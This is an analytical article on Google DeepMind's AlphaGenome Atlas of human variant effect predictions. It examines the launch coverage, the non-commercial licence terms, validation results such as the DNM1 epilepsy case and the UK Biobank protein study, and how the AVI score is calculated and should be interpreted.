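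Among variants in coding DNA, AlphaMissense rates only missense variants, which replace one amino acid with another. For the codon GAG, it can rate the change to GTG, which replaces glutamic acid with valine. It has no rating for the change to GAA, which leaves the protein the same, or to TAG, which ends it early. According to Switzerland Omics, the AVI score uses separate annotations of damage to the protein for changes such as TAG.

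The Atlas has entries for all three changes because AlphaGenome can predict how any of them would affect splicing or the amount of RNA. A researcher who believed Scientific American might look up a coding variant only in AlphaMissense, find a low rating, and never learn that the variant may destroy a splice site.

The mistake is easy to make. Avsec told Kahn that "AlphaMissense looks at proteins", while with AlphaGenome the team was "focusing on the regulatory part of the genome". That describes each model's main focus, but signals that control splicing also occur inside coding DNA, so the two models cover some of the same DNA.

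### The comparison with AlphaFold

DeepMind announced that the Atlas is more than 30 times larger than the AlphaFold Database, the company's best-known scientific resource. Scientific American, Constantin and SiliconANGLE all repeated the comparison.

The figure refers to storage. A petabyte divided by 30 is about 33 terabytes, so the AlphaFold Database must be somewhat smaller than that. The Atlas is larger because it has about 45 times as many entries, with 9 billion variants compared with some 200 million protein structures. It stores about 110 kilobytes per variant, while the AlphaFold Database stores at most about 165 kilobytes per structure.

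The dataset's size is also a poor measure of its usefulness. Many of the roughly 27,000 predictions for each variant describe similar measurements in similar cells, and for a harmless variant most of them are probably close to zero. Switzerland Omics lists three genome-wide files for download: the summary table of AVI scores, the combined splicing scores (20.6 gigabytes) and the breakdown of each AVI score (283.9 gigabytes). Together they total 393 gigabytes, less than 0.05% of the full petabyte.

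Scientific American adds that the Atlas is "far less accurate" than AlphaFold's database, but gives no source for this judgement. Kahn reports a milder comparison by Avsec, who said the predictions were not, overall, as accurate as AlphaFold's predictions of protein structure.

No single measure of accuracy applies to both AlphaFold and AlphaGenome. In a 2020 contest that compared predictions with newly determined protein structures, AlphaFold had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, and the organizers regarded a score of about 90 as competitive with experiment. AlphaGenome's predictions have a correlation of 0.50 with measured changes in gene activity, or 0.10 when only the size of the change counts, which clearly falls well short of what an experiment would tell a researcher. "Far less accurate" is therefore a reasonable description of AlphaGenome's predictions of how much a variant changes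 a gene's activity. The description is less fair to the model's splicing predictions, which are among the best available.

AlphaFold also has a practical advantage over the Atlas that the launch reports didn't mention. Its database gives a confidence score for every amino acid in each structure, so a biologist can see which parts of the prediction to distrust. DeepMind's list of the Atlas's contents includes no equivalent. An entry for a variant in a distant enhancer looks much like one for a variant at a splice site, and users have to know for themselves to trust the first less.

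### Free access and paid licences

*Fortune*, The Next Web and SiliconANGLE call the Atlas free, and all three limit this to academic or non-commercial use, though sometimes only later in the article. *Scientific American* says only that commercial users will have to license it. Companies were to get access through Google Cloud "soon". Constantin notes that Google had published no prices.

This differs from AlphaFold's database, which companies may use without paying. Scientific American points out the difference and adds that AlphaFold's free access "reportedly" caused recent upheaval at DeepMind, including its former chief Demis Hassabis's move to Alphabet. The magazine names no source for this, and Kahn does not mention it in a longer passage on licensing.

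Kohli told reporters that Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company in drug discovery, would have access to the Atlas but would also need a commercial licence. He did not give the terms. Alphabet owns both companies, so whatever Isomorphic pays stays within the group. A rival drug company would care whether it gets the same data at the same time and on similar terms, which the launch reports do not cover.

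Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome API Additional Terms of Service* (2025) show what Google means by "non-commercial". The terms predate the Atlas, but the API is one way to reach it. Individuals, universities, non-profit and research institutes, and educational and government bodies may use the API. Companies may not, even for non-commercial work, with an exception for journalism. A university laboratory may not use it for research on behalf of a company, and nobody may use the output to train a similar model. Google can also introduce fees with a month's notice.

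The terms also prohibit clinical use by anyone. A geneticist at a public research hospital could therefore use the predictions to study a disease but not to decide how to treat a patient. Google wrote on its company blog that the website is "democratizing access for clinical researchers and biologists worldwide", which is compatible with the terms if readers understand it to mean access for research and not for patient care.

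Sharing the data is also complicated, because the 2025 terms require anyone who republishes AlphaGenome's output to pass on the restrictions. Birney's institute plans to build the AVI score into the Ensembl Variant Effect Predictor, a free tool that companies also use. In the statement Kahn quotes, Birney said that such tools reach their full value when they are "open and plugged into the wider data ecosystem". If similar restrictions apply to the AVI score, his institute will need either a separate agreement with Google or a way to treat commercial users differently.

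According to the launch post, companies could already use the AlphaGenome model itself through Google Cloud. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* exempt AlphaGenome from a general ban on commercial use of experimental products. A drug company could therefore run the model on the few thousand variants it cared about, but it would have to repeat DeepMind's entire computation to reproduce the whole Atlas.

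Constantin also mentions the European Union's AI Act, which exempts some research from its rules. According to the article's subheading, the split between free academic use and paid access is "exactly the boundary" that determines this exemption. The two boundaries are not quite the same, because the exemption depends on purpose. It covers AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, which companies can also do.

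Kohli's comparison with the Human Genome Project looks weaker on openness. In 1996 the project's leaders agreed to release new stretches of sequence within 24 hours for anyone to use, and companies could download them on the same terms as universities. DeepMind has no obligation to do the same with predictions it paid to compute, but the Atlas is less open than the project it is presented as continuing.

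### Predictions reported as effects

*Fortune*'s headline contains the word "predictions", and *Scientific American*'s opening says that the database "charts predictions of the possible effects" of variants. Other headlines were less precise. *Nature*'s describes the Atlas as charting effects, and SiliconANGLE's describes it as mapping DNA changes. Even *Scientific American* later writes that the AVI score ranks each variant "by how much it affects function", although the ranking is based on the effects the models predict.

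Headlines have to be short, and the articles below them usually use the word "predict" early on. The looser language was already in Google's own announcements. DeepMind's launch post calls the Atlas "a predictive map" in its title, but its first paragraph describes "the most comprehensive catalogue of how genetic mutations affect molecular biology", a phrase Google's company blog also uses. Read literally, that description would mean that scientists know what all 9 billion variants do.

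In its press release, which NIHR Exeter BRC carried on 10 September as *Exeter researcher pioneers AlphaGenome Atlas* (2026), the University of Exeter said that the Atlas gives each variant a number, and that "the higher this number, the more likely it is that the variant causes disease". This number, the AVI score, is a ranking, and a high score means only that a variant ranks near the top for predicted impact. The day before, Switzerland Omics had warned against reading the score as the probability that a variant is harmful.

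The Exeter version could easily mislead a family that finds a high score for a child's variant. AlphaGenome may have overestimated the variant's effect. Even if the variant does reduce a gene's activity, the child may have a second, working copy that makes enough of the protein, or the gene may have nothing to do with the child's symptoms.

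## The results behind the launch reports

The launch coverage included one case in which laboratory tests supported the high score of a patient's variant. Reporters also described a ranking test on patients with a known diagnosis, a study of blood proteins in British volunteers, and work on DNA motifs. These results all come from the preprint that DeepMind released with the Atlas, *In silico mutagenesis of the entire human genome* (Cheng, Taylor, Nicolaisen and colleagues, 2026).

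### The *DNM1* case

Laura Covill and Anne O'Donnell-Luria of the Broad Institute and their colleagues worked with the GREGoR Consortium, which studies unexplained rare genetic disorders. They went back to several unsolved cases and used the AVI score to rank the patients' variants. In a patient with epileptic encephalopathy, a severe epilepsy that also impairs the brain's development or function, the score pointed them to a variant in *DNM1*. Neurons need this gene's protein, dynamin-1, to recycle the sacs that hold their chemical signals.

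Google DeepMind says that earlier research had overlooked the variant. RNA sequencing is the usual way to detect a splicing fault, because it shows how cells have joined the pieces of a gene. But doctors can take blood far more easily than brain tissue, and blood cells barely use the relevant part of *DNM1*. Kahn reports that the patient's blood RNA was therefore inconclusive.

Splicing accounted for 69% of the variant's AVI score, so the researchers knew what to test. AlphaGenome predicted that the variant creates a false splice site in a version of the gene found only in the brain, and that the resulting protein is 13 amino acids longer. Those amino acids take 39 extra letters of RNA. Because the cell reads RNA three letters at a time and 39 is a multiple of three, the rest of the protein stays the same.

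Switzerland Omics uses an example from the paper, a G-to-A change at position 128,225,994 on chromosome 9. The position is inside *DNM1*, so this is presumably the patient's variant. The stretches that cells cut out of RNA nearly always end in the letters AG, and changing a G to an A just before another G can create a false ending.

Earlier evidence had suggested that a slightly longer dynamin-1 could be harmful. In 2022 Parthasarathy and colleagues described eight people with a similar epilepsy who shared a different splicing variant in *DNM1*, which adds only two amino acids. Dynamin molecules work by assembling into spirals, so faulty ones can interfere with healthy ones, and a second, normal copy of the gene does not prevent the disease.

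To check the splicing prediction, the Atlas team tested 796 variants in a 265-letter stretch of *DNM1* in five cell lines, measuring how often the cells used the alternative splice sites. A stretch of that length has 795 possible single-letter changes, so the screen must have covered nearly all of them. The screen confirmed the prediction and also found nearby variants with similar effects, which could help if another patient has one of them.

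The patient's variant is now classed as "likely pathogenic", which in clinical guidelines means more than 90% certainty. In *DeepMind全新基因组“图谱”绘制90亿个人类基因突变的影响*, a report for the newspaper *China Science Daily*, Wen Lele (文乐乐, 2026) calls the variant a possible cause. Some doubt is reasonable because the screen measured splicing in cell lines, not what the longer protein does in a neuron.

The launch reports describe only this one success, although the researchers re-examined several cases. Without knowing how many cases were unsuccessful, nobody can say how often a family should expect a result like this.

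### A lead of 0.003

The team also used the *DNM1* screen to compare AlphaGenome with other models that predict splicing, scoring each by the area under its precision–recall curve. At each point down a model's ranking of variants, precision is the share of variants so far that change splicing, and recall is the share of all splice-changing variants found so far. A perfect ranking has an area of 1, while a random one has an area roughly equal to the proportion of splice-changing variants in the whole set.

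According to Switzerland Omics, AlphaGenome's combined splicing score reached 0.943, as did the splicing part of the AVI score, which is derived from it. SpliceAI, which the sequencing company Illumina introduced in 2019, reached 0.940, and Pangolin, a newer academic model, reached 0.939.

These differences are tiny. The area is roughly the average precision at the ranks of the variants that truly change splicing. If there were 100 such variants (a round number for illustration), a gap of 0.003 in the average would be a gap of 0.3 in the total. A model could lose that much by ranking one variant too low, at a point where precision had dropped from 0.95 to 0.65. If the experiment were repeated, ordinary noise could easily change the order of the three models. The variants also all lie around the same few splice sites, so the screen provides little evidence about how the models compare elsewhere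 in the genome.

The screen is good evidence that AlphaGenome can predict splicing in this part of *DNM1*, but it doesn't show that the model is better than SpliceAI, which geneticists had been using for seven years. SpliceAI might well have picked out the patient's variant too, though that isn't certain, since ranking variants within 265 letters is much easier than finding one in a whole genome. The Atlas may have helped mainly by putting the splicing prediction into a single ranking with everything else, so that somebody looked at it.

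### Finding the known cause in solved cases

The team tested the AVI score on patients whose causal variant GREGoR had already identified, which gives a better idea of how often the score helps. The AVI score ranked that variant among the patient's top 50 candidates in 29.5% of cases, compared with 12.5% for the older CADD score.

In the other 70.5% of cases, the causal variant ranked below 50th, so a researcher who examined only the top 50 candidates in the AVI ranking would have missed it. When the causal variant was in the top 50, the researcher would still have had to work out which candidate was responsible.

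Both scores did far better than chance. If a patient has 5,000 candidate variants, 50 picked at random will include the causal one only 1% of the time. But a variant can have a large effect on a gene and still have nothing to do with the patient's illness. A healthy person typically carries about 100 variants that appear to disable a gene, and variants like these can crowd the top of a list ranked without considering symptoms.

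Geneticists don't rely on one score alone. They also use programs such as Exomiser to compare the patient's symptoms with what is known about each gene, and the parents' DNA to find which variants are new in the child. The 29.5% therefore doesn't measure how many patients doctors could diagnose with the Atlas.

The choice of patients could bias the result either way. Solved cases are probably easier than unsolved ones, so the score may do worse on the patients who most need it. But if researchers used CADD to solve some of these cases, the test would favour CADD. Kahn does not report how many cases there were or how many had a non-coding cause, which matters because non-coding variants are the main reason for building the Atlas. A stronger test would rank new patients' variants before they are diagnosed, then compare the rankings with the diagnoses.

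### Blood proteins in 54,189 people

Gareth Hawkes used the Atlas to find rare non-coding variants that affect how much of a protein circulates in the blood. He had the whole genomes of up to 54,189 UK Biobank participants and their levels of 2,028 proteins.

For this analysis, a variant counted as rare if fewer than one in 1,000 copies of the chromosome carried it. The 54,189 people have 108,378 copies between them, so a rare variant could appear at most 108 times, and many would appear only once or twice. With so few carriers, the effect of a single variant is very hard to distinguish from chance.

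Geneticists get around this with rare-variant association tests, which check whether a group of rare variants, taken together, is linked to a trait. The simplest, the burden test, counts how many variants from the group each person carries and checks whether people with more of them tend to have higher or lower levels of the protein. It works best when most of the variants act in the same direction. SKAT also works when some raise the level and others lower it, and ACAT-V is meant for groups in which only a few variants have an effect. ACAT-O combines the results of all three.

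Hawkes used these existing tests but changed the groups. He took conventional sets of non-coding variants and kept only those in the top 1% of AlphaGenome or AVI predictions. Switzerland Omics gives the figures for one region, just upstream of the gene *PLA2G7*:

| Variants included | Number | Test with the lowest P value | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rare variants in the region | 526 | ACAT-O | 1.10 × 10⁻⁸ |
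| Those selected with JARVIS, an older score | 33 | ACAT-O | 3.59 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Top 1% by AVI score | 4 | Burden | 1.74 × 10⁻¹³ |

A P value is the probability of getting a result at least this strong if the variants had no effect. A value of 1.10 × 10⁻⁸ would be convincing in a single test, but a study that runs a huge number of tests needs a stricter threshold, which the unfiltered group did not meet.

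The four remaining variants were associated with a large drop in the protein, of 1.73 standard deviations. If the protein's level follows a bell curve, a drop that size would take someone from the average to below about 96% of people.

This result probably depends on fewer than two dozen of the 54,189 people, carriers with unusually little of the protein in their blood. A P value of 1.74 × 10⁻¹³ corresponds to an effect about 7.4 times its standard error, so the standard error is about 0.23. The standard error for a group of *n* carriers is roughly 1/√*n*, which makes *n* about 18.

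The same numbers show why removing harmless variants helps. Suppose a group contains *m* variants, each with *c* carriers, and *k* of them change the protein level by *β* standard deviations while the others do nothing. The strength of the burden test, measured in standard errors, is then about

*z* = *βk*√(*c*/*m*).

With only the four variants and their 18 carriers, *z* is 1.73 × 4 × √(4.5/4), or about 7.3. Adding back the other 522 variants, with the same number of carriers each and no effect, increases the group to 2,367 carriers. Only 18 of them have low levels, so the average drop shrinks to 0.013 standard deviations and *z* falls to 0.6, too low for the burden test to detect the effect.

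The real unfiltered group did much better than this because ACAT-O can still detect a signal from a few variants among many. The Atlas was also not the only way to find the signal, since JARVIS alone produced slightly more than half of the improvement in the P value, counted in powers of ten.

### What "22% more" counts

Across all the proteins, Hawkes found 22% more independent links between groups of rare non-coding variants and protein levels when he filtered with the Atlas than when he did not. After he accounted for individual variants already known to affect the proteins, 241 groups remained, and 177 of them (73%) had come from filtering with the Atlas.

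More of the signals also came from burden tests and SKAT, and fewer from ACAT-V. Burden tests and SKAT do better when more of a group's variants have an effect, so this shift would be expected if the filter mostly removed variants with no effect. The shift is better evidence for the filter than the *PLA2G7* example, which DeepMind could have picked because it was unusually striking.

Hawkes's 22% figure comes from counting statistical links to protein levels in volunteers, and it does not measure diagnostic accuracy. For that, he would have needed patients with known diagnoses and a count of the correct and incorrect answers. A low level of a protein is not necessarily a disease. The drug darapladib blocks the enzyme that *PLA2G7* encodes, and it failed in two large heart-disease trials published in 2014, so even a strong link to the amount of this protein may reveal little about a person's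 health.

The analysis also does not prove what any one variant does. Google DeepMind writes that it let Hawkes "pinpoint specific regulatory variants driving the abundance" of proteins, including the one from *PLA2G7* and an oxygen sensor from *EGLN1*. That is more than a burden test can show. The drop of 1.73 standard deviations is an average over four variants. If each had the same number of carriers, three variants with a drop of 2.3 each and one with no effect would give the same average.

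The test also doesn't show how the variants lower the protein. They might weaken a binding site for a transcription factor or affect the RNA in some other way. To find out, researchers would have to put each of the four variants separately into cells that make the protein, then measure the result. Switzerland Omics adds that a successful AVI filter can't automatically be credited to AlphaGenome, because the score also uses other information, such as whether evolution has preserved a DNA letter across species.

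### Nineteen regions for body mass index

Hawkes also applied the method to body mass index. He started with hundreds of millions of non-coding variants in UK Biobank, kept the 1% with the highest predicted impact, and found 19 regions of the genome linked to the trait.

Neither Google DeepMind nor the University of Exeter says how many regions the same analysis would have found without the Atlas, so the 19 regions cannot be counted as an improvement in the way the 22% can. They are also harder to interpret than the protein results. When rare variants next to *PLA2G7* are associated with low levels of the protein that gene encodes, the obvious explanation is that they reduce the gene's activity. Body mass index, however, depends on appetite, metabolism and many other factors, and studies of common variants had already linked it to hundreds of regions. Researchers following up one of the 19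 regions would first have to find out which gene is involved and in which tissue. DeepMind and the university both present the regions as starting points for further research, which seems right.

### Sorting transcription factors

Julia Zeitlinger and Melanie Weilert of the Stowers Institute used the Atlas to study what different transcription factors do after attaching to DNA. Some only loosen the chromatin, while others can also turn the gene on or off. Zeitlinger told Kahn that the motif maps helped separate out repressors that leave the DNA accessible but keep the gene from switching on.

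The Atlas is well suited to this because it predicts accessibility and gene activity separately. If changing a motif lowers predicted accessibility but hardly affects predicted RNA levels, the protein that binds there probably just opens the DNA. If accessibility stays the same and RNA levels rise, the protein probably represses the gene. Researchers can make the same comparison in different cell types, because the same motif may have different effects in each.

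To check some of the predicted binding sites, the Atlas team ran ChIP-nexus experiments on three transcription factors. In this method, an enzyme trims the DNA around an attached protein until the protein blocks it, which shows the protein's position with nearly single-letter precision. The experiments found the proteins' footprints at the predicted motifs, including some differences between cell types.

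That is direct evidence, but it covers three of the roughly 1,600 human transcription factors and shows only that the proteins attach at those places. As Laurence Moran's criticism of the original model implies, a protein can bind to DNA without doing anything useful there, so it would take a separate experiment to show whether the protein opens the chromatin or represses a gene.

Zeitlinger told Kahn that mapping thousands of these sites without the Atlas "would not have been possible" because the laboratory work takes so much effort. She also said that four decades of such work had validated only a tiny share of the motifs the model predicts. Researchers can therefore use the catalogue to find many more experiments than laboratories have done so far, but most of its entries are still hypotheses.

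### Who has repeated the results

By early December 2026, no outside group appears to have published a replication of any of these results. Covill, O'Donnell-Luria, Weilert, Hawkes and Zeitlinger are all among the contributors DeepMind credits. Around the time of the launch, Hawkes also led a workshop at Exeter, co-hosted by DeepMind, that included training in AlphaGenome. The people who chose the examples and ran the tests therefore all had some stake in the outcome. That doesn't make the findings wrong, and DeepMind needed people with patients' genomes and laboratory skills.

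The solved-case test would be fairly easy for others to try. A research group with its own solved patients could look up their single-letter variants in the downloadable table of AVI scores and see where the causal ones rank. Researchers can also apply for the UK Biobank data and, if approved, rerun the protein analysis. Rerunning it would catch mistakes in the calculation, but a new set of volunteers would be a stronger test of the findings. With perhaps 18 carriers in the *PLA2G7* group, the same four variants may not appear in another study. Researchers would have to look for other high-scoring variants in the same region and check whether those carriers have low levels of the protein too.

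Researchers could also repeat the work with AlphaGenome 2. Gayoso and colleagues provide precomputed scores from the new model for 7 million common variants. That collection doesn't include rare variants like those in Hawkes's groups, so researchers would have to run the model on them first.

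## How the AVI score is calculated and what its values mean

Many users of the Atlas will look first, and perhaps only, at the AVI score, which drew researchers' attention to the *DNM1* variant. A small neural network calculates the score from 18 inputs, and DeepMind then converts it into a rank among all 9 billion single-letter variants. DeepMind trained the network to predict whether a variant is rare in the population, so the result is not a probability of disease, though people can easily mistake it for one.

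### The 18 inputs

Ten of the inputs summarize AlphaGenome's predictions, according to Switzerland Omics. Two describe how open the chromatin is, as the laboratory methods DNase-seq and ATAC-seq would measure it. One covers the binding of transcription factors, and another covers the chemical marks on histones, the proteins that DNA wraps around. Two cover where the copying of DNA into RNA starts, and one covers how much RNA the cell makes. The other three cover splicing, the folding of DNA, and polyadenylation, the step that ends an RNA molecule and gives it a tail.

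These ten numbers summarize about 27,000 predictions per variant, and the most important information they leave out is the cell type. A variant with a predicted effect in neurons can get the same AVI score as one with a predicted effect in the liver, so users have to check the full predictions to tell them apart.

Four inputs cover damage to proteins. One is the AlphaMissense score, and the other three are yes-or-no flags from Ensembl's Variant Effect Predictor. One flag marks variants that create a stop codon or shift the three-letter reading frame, another marks variants that remove a protein's start signal, and the third marks variants that remove its stop signal.

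Two more inputs measure conservation, or how little a stretch of DNA has changed between species, one across 470 mammal genomes and the other across 241. If a letter is the same in nearly all mammals, changes to it have probably been harmful. But a conservation score is normally given to a position as a whole, so it can't show which of the three possible changes there would be most harmful.

The last two inputs mark insertions and deletions, and both are zero for every single-letter variant. The protein inputs don't apply to most non-coding variants. That leaves 12 inputs for a typical non-coding variant, ten from AlphaGenome and two on conservation.

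In its launch post, Google DeepMind writes that AVI "combines the strengths of AlphaGenome and AlphaMissense". This description omits conservation, which also contributes to the score and which some of the best earlier tools for non-coding DNA relied on. A non-coding variant may therefore get a high score partly because the DNA letter it changes has stayed the same across mammals, even if AlphaGenome predicts only a modest effect.

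None of the 18 inputs records how far a variant is from the gene it affects. AlphaGenome underestimates the influence of very distant enhancers on gene activity, and the AVI network has no direct way to correct for that. The chromatin inputs may partly compensate, because they describe the DNA right around the variant.

DeepMind also can't simply feed AlphaGenome 2's predictions into the same network. One of AVI's ten AlphaGenome inputs is the predicted results of PRO-cap, a method of finding where cells start copying DNA into RNA, and Google DeepMind's *FAQs* still direct users to the first model for those predictions.

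### Fixed weights and generated weights

The simplest way to combine several pieces of evidence is to multiply each by a fixed weight and add up the results. AVI does this with 16 of its inputs, all except the two that mark insertions and deletions. It also has a second set of weights, which a neural network generates afresh for each variant. For a single-letter variant, the calculation is

raw score = Σ (*fᵢ* + *vᵢ*) *xᵢ* + *b*

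where *xᵢ* is the value of input *i*, *fᵢ* is its fixed weight, *vᵢ* is the weight generated for this variant, and Σ means adding up over the 16 inputs. The offset *b* also has a fixed part and a part specific to the variant. Insertions and deletions get a further adjustment.

The generated weights let the importance of one input depend on the others. In an invented example, two variants both have a splicing value of 2, and the fixed weight for splicing is 0.3. The network generates an extra weight of 0.2 for the first variant, which is at a poorly conserved position, and 0.9 for the second, which is at a highly conserved one. Splicing then adds 1.0 to the first variant's score and 2.4 to the second's. With fixed weights alone, it would add 0.6 to both.

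The network is tiny, with two layers of 16 or 32 units and about 2,000 adjustable numbers in the larger version. DeepMind trained many versions, selected six that differ in size and in some details of how they generate the weights, and averaged their raw scores.

DeepMind breaks down each score using SHAP, a method based on game theory for dividing a payout among players. For each input, SHAP calculates how much the score changes when that input is added to the others, averaged over the possible orders of adding them. These contributions can be added together, so DeepMind could attribute 69% of the *DNM1* variant's score to splicing. But they show how the network calculates the score, not what happens in a cell. For example, DNase-seq and ATAC-seq measure nearly the same thing, so SHAP may split the credit between them and make each look less important than it would be alone.

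### Rarity as a stand-in for harm

A network like this needs a large number of examples with labels, and clinical laboratories have classified relatively few non-coding variants. DeepMind took its labels from gnomAD instead. A variant counts as "proxy impactful" if its frequency is below 0.1% in every ancestry group, and as "proxy neutral" if it reaches 0.1% in at least one. (DeepMind leaves out variants at 99.9% or more, which nearly everyone carries.)

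The frequency is a cautious estimate that allows for chance. A group of 10,000 people has 20,000 copies of most chromosomes, so a variant found on 20 of those copies has a frequency of exactly 0.1% in the group. But a variant could appear 20 times by chance while being rarer in the wider population, so the estimate does not exceed 0.1% until the variant appears about 29 times.

Natural selection is the reason for using rarity. People with a seriously harmful variant tend to have fewer children, so the variant seldom spreads. A variant carried by thousands of people has usually passed through many generations without doing much damage.

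Most rare variants are rare simply because they are new, so a rare variant isn't necessarily harmful. Each child is born with about 70 genetic changes that neither parent has, and nearly all are harmless. Most variants in the "impactful" class are therefore probably harmless too.

This does less damage to the ranking than one might expect. Suppose that a fraction *h* of the rare variants are truly harmful, and that the rest have the same mix of input values as the common ones. Take some pattern of inputs, such as a strong splicing effect at a conserved position, that occurs *r* times as often among harmful variants as among neutral ones. That pattern will be

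1 − *h* + *hr*

times as frequent in the rare class as in the common class. The result rises with *r* whatever the value of *h*, so with enough data the network should learn the same order as it would from perfect labels.

But the mislabelling shrinks the differences. If *h* is 5% and *r* is 10, the pattern is only 1.45 times as frequent in the rare class as in the other. With equal numbers in both classes, the network would give a variant with that pattern a 59% chance of being in the rare class, whereas with perfect labels it would give it a 91% chance of being harmful. So the raw score isn't a probability of harm, even before DeepMind turns it into a rank.

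The argument assumes that harmless rare variants look like common ones, but differences in mutation rates could make that untrue. A C followed by a G changes to a T about ten times as often as a typical letter changes, so the same variant can arise in many unrelated families. DeepMind therefore balanced the two classes within 96 groups of single-letter variants, one for each combination of six types of change (counting matching changes on the two strands as the same) and 16 possible pairs of neighbouring letters. As a result, the network can't do well just by recognising mutations that happen often.

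A harder problem to fix is that DeepMind's rule labels some common but harmful variants "neutral". One is the sickle-cell variant, which causes a serious disease in people with two copies. Several percent of chromosomes in people of African ancestry carry it, because a single copy protects against malaria. Another is the main variant behind *APOE* ε4, the best-known genetic risk factor for late-onset Alzheimer's disease, which does most of its harm after people have had their children. The network has no input for a variant's frequency, so it may still give both variants high scores, but its training labels favor low ones.

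Most of the 9 billion possible variants do not appear in gnomAD. Some of the missing variants are so harmful that no embryo with them survives, and the network has to score these by extrapolating from milder ones.

Switzerland Omics calls the 0.1% cutoff "pragmatic but somewhat arbitrary", since it splits a continuous quantity in two. Variants at 0.11% and 40% get the same label, while one at 0.09% gets the opposite label. But the site approves of DeepMind's decision not to train on clinical classifications. The decision seems right, since those classifications are concentrated in genes that doctors already test.

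### From raw score to rank

DeepMind ranks every single-letter variant by its raw score and converts the rank with a logarithm:

AVI = −10 × log₁₀(fraction of variants ranked at or above this one)

| AVI score | Position in the ranking | Variants at or above it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Top 50% | About 4.5 billion |
| 10 | Top 10% | About 900 million |
| 20 | Top 1% | About 90 million |
| 30 | Top 0.1% | About 9 million |
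| 40 | Top 0.01% | About 900,000 |

Every 10 points reduce the group to a tenth, and every 3 points roughly halve it. The highest possible score is just under 100.

Geneticists know this scale from CADD, and before that from DNA sequencing, where it has a different meaning. Sequencing machines give each letter they read a quality score, calculated from the probability that the letter is wrong. Element Biosciences' *Measuring the Accuracy of Element AVITI™ Sequencing Data* explains that a score of 30 stands for one error in 1,000 letters and a score of 20 for one in 100. A sequencing score of 20 therefore means 99% confidence that the letter is right. Anyone who reads AVI the same way will wrongly take a score of 20 to mean a 99% chance that the variant causes disease.

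A rank in the top 1% can't by itself show that a variant is harmful, because the top 1% would contain 90 million variants even if every one were harmless. In DeepMind's own test on solved cases, the causal variant was among a patient's 50 highest-ranked candidates 29.5% of the time, so a candidate in the top 50 had, on average, about a 0.6% chance of being the causal one.

The ranking also covers coding and non-coding DNA together, and coding variants probably take up far more than their share of the high ranks. All of the about 71 million possible missense variants would fit into the top 1%, though they won't all rank that high, since AlphaMissense rates more than half of them as likely to be harmless. A non-coding variant with a score of 15 may therefore rank higher among non-coding variants than it does in the combined ranking.

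Two other DeepMind scores add to the confusion. AlphaMissense gives each missense variant a number between 0 and 1, meant as a probability. According to the European Bioinformatics Institute's training page *Understanding pathogenicity scores from AlphaMissense*, a score of 0.8 means that about eight in ten variants with that score are likely to cause disease. The original AlphaGenome model also offers "quantile scores", which compare a variant's predicted effect with those of common variants. A quantile score of 0.99 and an AVI score of 20 both mean the top 1%, but AVI compares a variant with every possible single-letter variant, not just common ones.

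### What is right in Exeter's description

The University of Exeter said that a variant with a higher score is "more likely" to cause disease, which is true as a rule about large groups of variants. A million variants with scores above 30 would almost certainly include more that cause disease than a million with scores below 10.

A variant with a high score can still be very unlikely to explain a patient's illness, which the university doesn't mention. If a variant picked at random has a one-in-a-million chance of explaining the illness, and a high score makes that 100 times more likely, the chance is still only one in 10,000. The rule can also fail for a particular pair of variants. A variant with a score of 25 in a gene that people can do without is less worrying than one with a score of 18 in a gene that matches the patient's symptoms.

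A variant can also have a large effect on a gene without being harmful. For example, a variant that completely switches off a gene can still become common if people do well without that gene, and it would be labeled neutral in AVI's training data.

In a Chinese-language tutorial on the Atlas, published on a Taiwanese programming site on 24 September, a writer using the name ARiN compared a high AVI score to being in the tallest 1% of a school. Basketball scouts may take an interest in such a pupil, but height alone doesn't get anyone into the NBA.

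### Tests in edited cells

DeepMind compared AVI with ten saturation genome-editing screens, which measure what variants do in living cells. In the best-known example, from 2018, Greg Findlay and colleagues made nearly 4,000 single-letter changes in the cancer gene *BRCA1*. They used human cells that die without a working copy of the gene, and counted how often each variant turned up in the cells' DNA as the days passed. Variants that broke the gene disappeared. (Findlay is among the people DeepMind thanks for support or feedback on the Atlas.)

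Switzerland Omics reports that AVI had the highest rank correlation with the measured effects in eight of the ten screens. Against one equally good rival, AVI would win eight or more screens by luck about 5% of the time, and against several the chance would be much smaller. AVI's lead is therefore probably real, but the number of wins doesn't show how large the lead is or how strong AVI's correlations were.

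These screens usually cover the coding parts of a gene and the few letters on either side, where AVI's protein and splicing inputs matter most. A good result is encouraging for a variant like the one in *DNM1*, but provides little evidence about enhancers.

### Results on ClinVar

ClinVar is a public database in which laboratories and clinics record whether they consider a variant harmful ("pathogenic") or harmless ("benign"). Cheng and colleagues tested how well AVI separates the two, using the area under the precision–recall curve. *AlphaGenome Atlas: Complete Guide*, an unofficial guide on the website Agentpedia, lists these results from Google DeepMind's preprint:

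| Type of single-letter variant | AVI | Best rival | Rival's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-altering | 0.90 | 0.86 | GPN-Star-V |
| Intronic (in the parts of a gene that splicing removes) | 0.76 | 0.44 | GPN-Star-V |
| Synonymous (coding, but with no change to the protein) | 0.57 | 0.35 | CADD |
| 3′ UTR (after the protein's instructions) | 0.50 | 0.18 | GPN-Star-M |
| 5′ UTR (before the protein's instructions) | 0.26 | 0.27 | GPN-Star-V |

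GPN-Star is a family of models that learn from comparisons between species; V stands for vertebrates and M for mammals. Figures are comparable only within a row, because even a random ranking would score higher in a class with a larger share of pathogenic variants.

The large leads are all outside the protein-altering class, since AlphaMissense and conservation had already left less room for improvement within it. Disease-causing intronic and synonymous variants in ClinVar mostly act by disrupting splicing, the effect AlphaGenome predicts best. SpliceAI, a specialist splicing model that nearly matched AlphaGenome in the *DNM1* screen, would be the obvious comparison, but the guide gives only the runner-up in each class. The lead over GPN-Star-V shows that a splicing prediction adds a lot to evolutionary evidence, which is less surprising than a large lead over SpliceAI would be.

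AVI's near-tie in the 5′ UTR has a plausible biological explanation. A variant there can create a false start signal, so the cell makes less of the protein from the same amount of RNA. AlphaGenome predicts RNA but not how cells translate it into protein, and AVI's flag for a lost start signal doesn't cover a new one in the wrong place.

None of the five classes consists of distant enhancers, and ClinVar has very few disease-causing variants in such enhancers. Even if Google DeepMind's claim of "best-in-class performance across many variant pathogenicity and rare disease benchmarks" is true, researchers may learn little from it about performance in that part of the genome.

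### The circularity objection

On 9 September, the day after the launch, Switzerland Omics objected that ClinVar is not a fully independent test. Prediction tools often draw on gnomAD, conservation and existing annotations, and the experts who classify variants for ClinVar use much of the same evidence. The site argued that some circularity could remain even after researchers remove every variant that appears in both the training and the test data.

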